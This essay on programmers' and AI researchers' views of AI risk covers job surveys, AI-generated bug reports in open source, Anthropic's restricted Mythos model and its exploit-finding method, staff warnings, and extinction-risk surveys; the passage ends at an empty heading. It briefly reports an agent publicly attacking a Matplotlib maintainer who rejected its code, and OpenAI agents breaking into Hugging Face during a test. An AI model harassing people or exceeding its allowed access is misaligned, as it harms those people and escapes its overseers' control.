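In 2018 programmers were more excited than worried about the automation of jobs. They were still fairly relaxed in 2024, when Stack Overflow asked, "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" Of 28,142 professional developers, 69.6% said no, 11.7% said yes and 18.7% were not sure. People still learning to code were more anxious, and only 57.9% of the 4,068 who answered said no.

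The professionals' answer is less reassuring than it looks because the question was about their current jobs, and someone can feel safe in one job and still expect the next to be hard to find. The number of answers also suggests that Stack Overflow again asked only people who used AI, which would leave out anyone who avoided it because they feared for their job.

Most developers still saw no threat in 2025, but their share of all respondents had fallen from 68% to 64%. In October 2026, *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) reported growing distrust among developers about how AI might affect their jobs.

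Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses. Of the 18,876 people who answered a question about job satisfaction, 33% were not happy at work, 22% were happy and the rest were "complacent". Stack Overflow presents this as a decline. The unhappy share did rise from 28% in 2025, but it was 32% among professional developers in 2024, so 2026 looks more like a return to the earlier level than a new low. Unhappiness also has many causes besides AI.

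Comparing 2026 with earlier years also requires care. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the question about use changed from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work". The survey also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead counts those who write code as a primary part of their job. Respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own site, blog or email list. The number of respondents has more than halved since 2024, when over 65,000 people answered, presumably partly because some programmers now take their questions to an AI agent instead of Stack Overflow.

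The learners seem to have had better reason to worry than the professionals. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University found in payroll records that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared much better. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of that. But if AI mainly replaces the simple tasks that companies give to beginners, a survey of people who already have jobs is likely to miss the first losses.

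### Open-source projects and machine-written contributions

Open-source maintainers had a more immediate problem. Anyone can send a project a bug report or code change, and a maintainer, often unpaid, has to read it. AI made these contributions much easier to produce but not much easier to check, as it had with answers on Stack Overflow.

The best-known case is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project paid rewards for reports of security flaws, which gave people a reason to send in whatever an AI system produced. In January 2024 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about reports that were well written, detailed and wrong. By July 2025 he estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all submissions identified a real vulnerability. At that rate, if three people spend an hour each on every report,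 they spend a combined 57 hours on false reports for each real flaw.

Curl first tried milder measures. In May 2025 Stenberg said that the project would require reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and would ban people who sent slop. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports, giving up a programme that had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

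Other projects made rules about code:

- In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools. It cited copyright, quality and ethical concerns, including energy use.
- In October 2025 the council of Fedora, another version of Linux, allowed them, provided that contributors disclose significant use of AI and take responsibility for the result.

Gentoo has the same copyright concern that programmers raised about Copilot in 2021, but as a project that might accept somebody else's code when it accepts generated code. The ban is hard to enforce because a maintainer usually cannot prove how a good piece of code was written. Fedora's rule also depends on contributors' honesty, but it gives them less reason to lie.

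In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a small code change submitted by an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Outsiders don't know exactly how much the agent's anonymous owner had steered it, but Shambaugh had to deal with a public attack on his character either way.

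The case for accepting AI-assisted work is that some of it is very good. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible bugs found with AI tools, and the project fixed about 50 of them. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, praised the work, though he had been complaining about AI slop for well over a year. By the spring of 2026 he reported that competent reports had mostly replaced the slop and were arriving in greater numbers. Better models probably contributed as much to this change as the end of curl's rewards for bug reports. Attackers can use the same tools, so a project that refuses AI-assisted reports may leave its flaws for them to find. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 largely because it was very good at finding such flaws.

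Supporters also argue that maintainers should judge the code and not how someone wrote it, and that AI helps people who know a problem well but write poor English or little code. This is persuasive for a correct, well-tested fix, but less so for the small tasks that projects set aside for beginners, like the one the agent had taken at Matplotlib. A maintainer could often do such a task faster than they can review a newcomer's attempt, but reviews it anyway in the hope that the newcomer will stay and become a maintainer.

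## 2026: models withheld again and warnings from laboratory staff

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview but let only about 50 organisations use it, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By the next day programmers on Hacker News were discussing a 2019 article about GPT-2. Many thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for publicity. Later in the year, some current and former staff at Anthropic and OpenAI complained that the companies were not taking the danger seriously enough.

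### What Anthropic said the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. Anthropic's tests for both needed little human help, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off part of a computer and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each took a file, read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and reported what they found. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

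One of the flaws had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, software that nearly every major video service relies on. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever reached that number. But an attacker could build a frame with so many slices that one of them was number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty entry as a neighbouring block and write data outside the memory set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into an attack.

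The results for exploits were more alarming. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained it specifically for this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they were right, other companies would reach the same point just by improving their own models.

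Outsiders could check only a small part of this in April, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. For some of the unpatched flaws, they published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed in April. A hash doesn't show that a flaw is serious, but outside contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

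Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could fix flaws in their software before similar models became common. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards.

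### Three explanations on Hacker News

On 8 April, surprisetalk started a thread titled *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. One commenter wrote that they would also call their technology too dangerous for anyone but selected corporations if they were trying to sell it to those corporations. Another, who had read all of Anthropic's 250-page report on its model, found the model's hacking skills unparalleled and thought the delay worthwhile. Others defended OpenAI's 2019 warning because machine-written rubbish had since spread across the internet.

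AbuAssar (2026) posted a similar thread, *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release (2019)*, on 9 June. One commenter thought caution had made more sense in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine-written text would do, and called the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as a genuine warning. One person replied that it would have to delete its models and dissolve itself, a standard that no AI company still in business could meet.

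A third commenter joked that driving customers to Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, was brilliant marketing. This is a fair objection to the marketing theory, although publicity can be worth more than a few months' sales. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, called such claims "a great way to build buzz" but expected that this time the caution was warranted.

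A commenter in the June thread also argued that companies had trained language models on ordinary people's forum posts, books and free software, so withholding the models from those people was immoral. Programmers had earlier made a similar complaint about Copilot.

In other discussions that spring, Hacker News users suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. An Anthropic employee replied that this had played no part in the decision. Computing power was short by June, when Anthropic said it would remove its next model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. But a company short of computing power can raise prices or limit use without calling its product dangerous, so the shortage alone does not explain the warning well.

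The third explanation was that the danger was real. One user, who claimed to work for a competitor of Anthropic that had access to Mythos Preview, described security teams struggling with thousands of real bugs and design flaws. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this person had little reason to promote a rival.

### What Firefox, curl and others found

Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. A previous scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. The security writer Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's engineers judged the model as capable as the world's best security researchers, but had seen no flaw that an elite human could not have found. The comparison with Opus was not controlled, and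 Hacker News users pointed out that an older model with the same budget might have found many of the 271.

The results for curl were much less impressive. Its lead developer, Stenberg, did not run the model himself but received a report from someone with access. The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was notably better than the AI tools curl had already used. Those tools had removed many of the easier bugs, so this was an unusually hard test. But curl still had flaws to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release included 18 fixes after a community effort to search the code. One of the flaws was 25 years old, so the Mythos scan had apparently missed it.

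Anthropic later scanned curl again through a free service for open-source projects and in November sent its maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg did not know which model Anthropic had used. Still, by then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in 2026, nearly as many as its reward programme had produced in seven years. AI had clearly changed the work of finding flaws, whether or not Mythos Preview was responsible.

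Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and separated finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

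The evidence was less clear for finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, or Anthropic giving away up to $100 million of computing to look for vulnerabilities. AI-written security reports had also improved before Mythos Preview came out. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer quoted by The Decoder, had joked about their poor quality until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched."

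Sceptics relied heavily on a study by the security company AISLE, which found that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had given those models hints and shown them the relevant code, and recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a large program. All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in another, OpenBSD. When another company, Semgrep, gave several models the right files and simply asked for vulnerabilities, none found either flaw.

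The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. This seems about right. The danger Anthropic described was real, but people who thought the model was uniquely powerful at hacking were underestimating the others.

### The public version

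Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It was the first model of that class open to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the main restriction, in which separate programs check for requests about hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a single method that reliably defeated the restrictions, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Approved organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with some restrictions lifted.

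Anthropic later suspended access to both models and then restored it. A technologist's blog post, *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, says Anthropic withdrew Fable in response to the US government, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers after a government request. The blogger worried less about hacking than about an increasingly authoritarian government gaining influence over how AI models describe the world.

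### How the case compares with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Break-ins through unknown software flaws |
| Evidence at the announcement | Sample texts and test scores | Patched flaws, exploit tests and hashes of unpublished reports |
| First access | A small version for everyone, larger ones for a few research partners | About 50 organisations and nobody else |
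| How soon others caught up | A public copy after six months | By June GPT-5.5 was close on some tests but clearly behind on exploits |

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were easier to check than OpenAI's about GPT-2, at least for the flaws Anthropic could disclose, because a software flaw can be tested directly. The harm OpenAI feared depended on how people would react to fake text, which is hard to test in advance. Delay was also more useful in 2026, because a patched flaw stays patched on every computer that installs the update. A few months without GPT-2 did little to prepare anybody for fake text. In 2019 Howard compared releasing GPT-2 to publishing an unfixed software flaw, and that description was almost literally true of Mythos Preview.

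The delay was too short to fix everything, though. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and that the model found them faster than people could verify and patch them. Large companies also got a head start over small software businesses. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals in October.

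If other models had kept to Epoch AI's trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview at exploits around November 2026. Anthropic therefore probably gave defenders extra months, as OpenAI had in 2019, but this time defenders had a list of things to fix.

### Doubts about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Sceptics saw the story as another advertisement for OpenAI. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, Thickstun recalled GPT-2 and argued that when OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is, investors hear how powerful it is.

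Thickstun was right that OpenAI could profit from the story, but that does not make it false. METR, the research organisation that had measured developers' speed with AI, investigated independently and published its own account in August. A commenter in the June thread about GPT-2 had predicted that nobody would believe the laboratories if they accidentally released something dangerous, because their rhetoric had become so silly.

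### Warnings from staff, 2024 to 2026

Laboratory staff had begun to criticise their employers in public two years earlier. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

The next month, 13 current and former staff, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI said that it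 was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

By 2026 the complaints were blunter. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported this along with the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

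Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters in 2023, sided with Coxon on that question on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The usual objection is that if everyone who cares about safety leaves, those who remain will be less careful. Staff who stay can sometimes change a company's plans, as Google employees did over Project Maven in 2018. But they also help build the models and make the company look more responsible, so staying is worthwhile only if managers listen to them.

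The day after Bengio's post, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without seeing the messages. The three also feared that the company's announcements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement, which could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them.

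In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Neither company's reply contradicted the main claim. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

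### How freely staff can speak

Raising a concern at work often achieves little. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder, who led the study of the face-swapping volunteers, and three co-authors surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21. The workers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because doing so conflicted with the company's incentives or because they could not risk losing their income or their right to stay in the country. Researchers at the leading AI laboratories can usually find another job more easily than most of those workers, but many own shares and know commercial secrets.

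In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the "right to warn" letter, had refused even though he expected it to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI dropped them.

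Owning shares can lead employees to overstate or understate the dangers of AI. They may gain from talk of danger if investors treat it as a sign of progress, as Thickstun suspected. But a call to stop training or withhold the best model threatens the company's income. Staff who make such a call are arguing against their own financial interest, so they are more likely to be sincere, though they may still be wrong about the risk.

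Confidentiality restricts the details laboratory staff can share more than the general opinions they can express. Hubinger could publish a personal estimate of extinction risk while working for Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement about extinction. An employee who describes what an unreleased model did in a test may be revealing company secrets. The public therefore hears many broad fears from insiders but little of the specific evidence needed to check them.

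Fear of dismissal is harder to measure because people who stay silent leave no record, but the signatures on the 2024 letter are a clue. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, and six of the seven signers who gave their names had already left the company they were writing about.

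## What AI researchers said in surveys, 2016 to 2026

Researchers risk very little by answering an anonymous survey, whereas laboratory staff can lose their jobs for criticising their employer in public. A survey team can also ask similar people the same question before and after a release, which isn't possible with forum threads. The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the other, about 3% named existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, as their greatest worry about AI.

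### The same questions before and after ChatGPT

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2022 survey closed in August, four months before ChatGPT was released. The 2023 survey ran in October, after the release of GPT-4 and that year's two open letters. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 738 respondents in 2022, or 17% of those contacted, and 2,778 in 2023, or 15%.

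For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
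| Share giving that outcome at least 10% | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

After ChatGPT, researchers expected powerful AI much sooner, but they did not become more pessimistic about it. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points while extinction warnings were becoming front-page news. This supports the idea that the 2023 letters came more from a greater willingness to speak out than from a change in belief. Most of the increase in support for safety research also came before ChatGPT.

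Part of the fall from 48% to 38% may come from differences in who finished the survey. Only 73% of respondents finished it in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so if less worried people were more likely to give up in 2022, the 48% was too high. The steady median is also limited evidence that views stayed the same, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median can stay at 5% while many of the answers around it change. Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% when they put a very similar question to researchers who had published at two of the same conferences in 2019.

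AI Impacts also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving each respondent one of three versions of the question. The medians and means for 2023 are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares are from Grace and colleagues.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
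|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | none | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. Every version still shows that a large minority of AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe.

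In 2023, 86% of the same researchers also thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The share was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make weapons such as engineered viruses. But 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Seven months after the pause letter, only 5% said that "much slower" progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 16% chose "much faster".

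AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results.

### One greatest worry

From 20 June to 22 July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a survey that asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers with recent AI papers in an online archive. It analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the open question. It published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025 and the paper on worries, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a year later.

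The researchers tried sorting the answers with BERTopic, the program other teams used on forum posts, but found it unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One person sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, which the team discussed and revised before applying them to the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
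| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Training data | 1.1% |

The table leaves out more than thirty other categories, most of them small. No single worry dominated, and as many as a quarter of the answers concerned what people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of these answers described a specific use. An answer of "misuse" could mean misuse by a fraudster, a careless doctor or a government.

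Women were more likely than men to name bias (8% to 4%). People who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% to 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% to 10%).

### How both results can be true

A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity at some unknown date counts towards the 38% to 51%. The same researcher may be certain that AI is filling social media with lies today, and therefore answer "misinformation" when asked for one worry. So 40 of 100 researchers could give extinction at least a 10% chance, and only 3 of them name it as their greatest worry, without anyone contradicting themselves.

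If 86% of AI Impacts' respondents thought false information deserved serious concern and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, at least 24% must have held both views (86 + 38 − 100).

In the UCL survey, only 1.1% of researchers' answers about their greatest worry concerned training data. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked about it directly, more than 65% of respondents wanted some limit on what AI companies may train on, such as permission from creators or a way to opt out. Programmers and artists had been demanding this since Copilot and Stable Diffusion were released. Most researchers evidently agreed with them but worried more about something else, so the question about their greatest worry didn't capture this view.

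The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, and had further categories for advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. All five together come to at most 12%, which would put them above malicious use. That total includes people who weren't thinking of anything like extinction, so 12% is too high as an estimate of worry about existential risk, but 3% is probably too low. The team might also have counted the fear that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic as malicious use.

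Even so, the two results don't fit together easily. A 10% chance of extinction is an enormous danger, so a researcher who firmly believed in it would have good reason to name it first. Perhaps people who are asked about their worries name the problems they encounter at work, regardless of the size of the harm. Many may also be unsure of their probability estimates. Only 10.3% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

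### The dispute over wording and response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of AI Impacts' 2023 survey undermines its findings. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Some of the researchers AI Impacts invited had already complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. One of his objections was that some of them required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. On the main question, someone who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever being built, and would then have a 5% chance of causing an extremely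 bad outcome, would enter 5% even though they put the overall chance at 2.5%. But the three direct questions about extinction did not include that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. More specific questions might not have produced lower estimates, since the version that mentioned loss of control got the highest ones.

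Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and nearly everyone who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

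That last result is strong evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. It also means that people who had barely considered the subject gave much the same answer as those who had, so the number looks more like a shared rough guess than the result of analysis. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were assessing the risk carefully. Grace accepts that individual forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

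Alternatively, people may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". When Ezra Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about existential risk from AI, those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning, gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others. AI Impacts replies that somebody who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%.

Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people were less likely to respond. AI Impacts' data supports this, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. Their opinions were similar to everyone else's. But 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.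 A survey with more veterans might therefore have produced slightly lower estimates.

Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answered that funding for such surveys was easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents $50 each to make the sample more representative.

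AI Impacts had its own criticisms of the UCL survey. It put UCL's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey, and said UCL reported no attempt to reduce or measure bias in who responded. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, give their response rate as 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the survey. Counting only finished surveys, the rates would be about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts also objected that UCL had left out a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL team says it kept only those whose respondents had ticked a consent form, which probably explains the omissions.

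AI Impacts therefore has better evidence that its respondents resemble the researchers it invited. UCL's open question is better for finding out what people worry about, because it doesn't suggest an answer. But most of the people each team invited didn't reply, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

### Why smaller surveys give such different answers

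Estimates of extinction risk vary more with who responds than with almost anything else. Grace and colleagues collected or cite the first three medians below. The fourth is from a poll of attendees at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The fifth is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
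|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same forecasting project, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
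| Audience at Harvard, before the event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The outcomes differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. People seldom build a career on preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, so a poll of safety leaders leaves out most sceptics. This one also covers only the attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly. Some stressed that disempowerment is different from extinction, and one put extinction alone below 10%. The Harvard audience was also self-selected, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

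Selective response affects means more than medians. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 2%. The true mean is 4.8%. If half of the worried group respond but only a tenth of the others do, there are 50 worried respondents and 90 unworried ones, and the mean rises to 12%. The median stays at 2% because the worried group is still a minority. AI Impacts' median of 5% is therefore less sensitive to who responded than its mean of 16.2%.

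The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a discussion among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Other surveys used a much lower threshold than extinction. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who publish on language processing whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 6,323 researchers in the target population, 327 took part, and 36% of those agreed. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably call it plausible, so the result doesn't show how likely respondents thought such a catastrophe was.

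*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks, see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and then revise their own ratings. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no new precautions, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds.

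That sounds far more alarming than the other surveys' results, but "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. The estimates are also means, which a few very worried people can raise. Some participants had nominated themselves, and experts rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both could have raised the estimates.

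When the experts each chose their top three concerns from the full list, the results looked more like UCL's. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind that disagreement. Of 1,090 people emailed, 111 responded, mostly academics who had published at one large conference. Their answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can switch off if it misbehaves and one that expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

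The least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the usual term for Bostrom's argument that AI would tend to seek power whatever its goal. Field suggests that people communicating about safety should explain such ideas first. But worry may lead to familiarity as much as familiarity leads to worry, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme.

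### Opinions since capable agents

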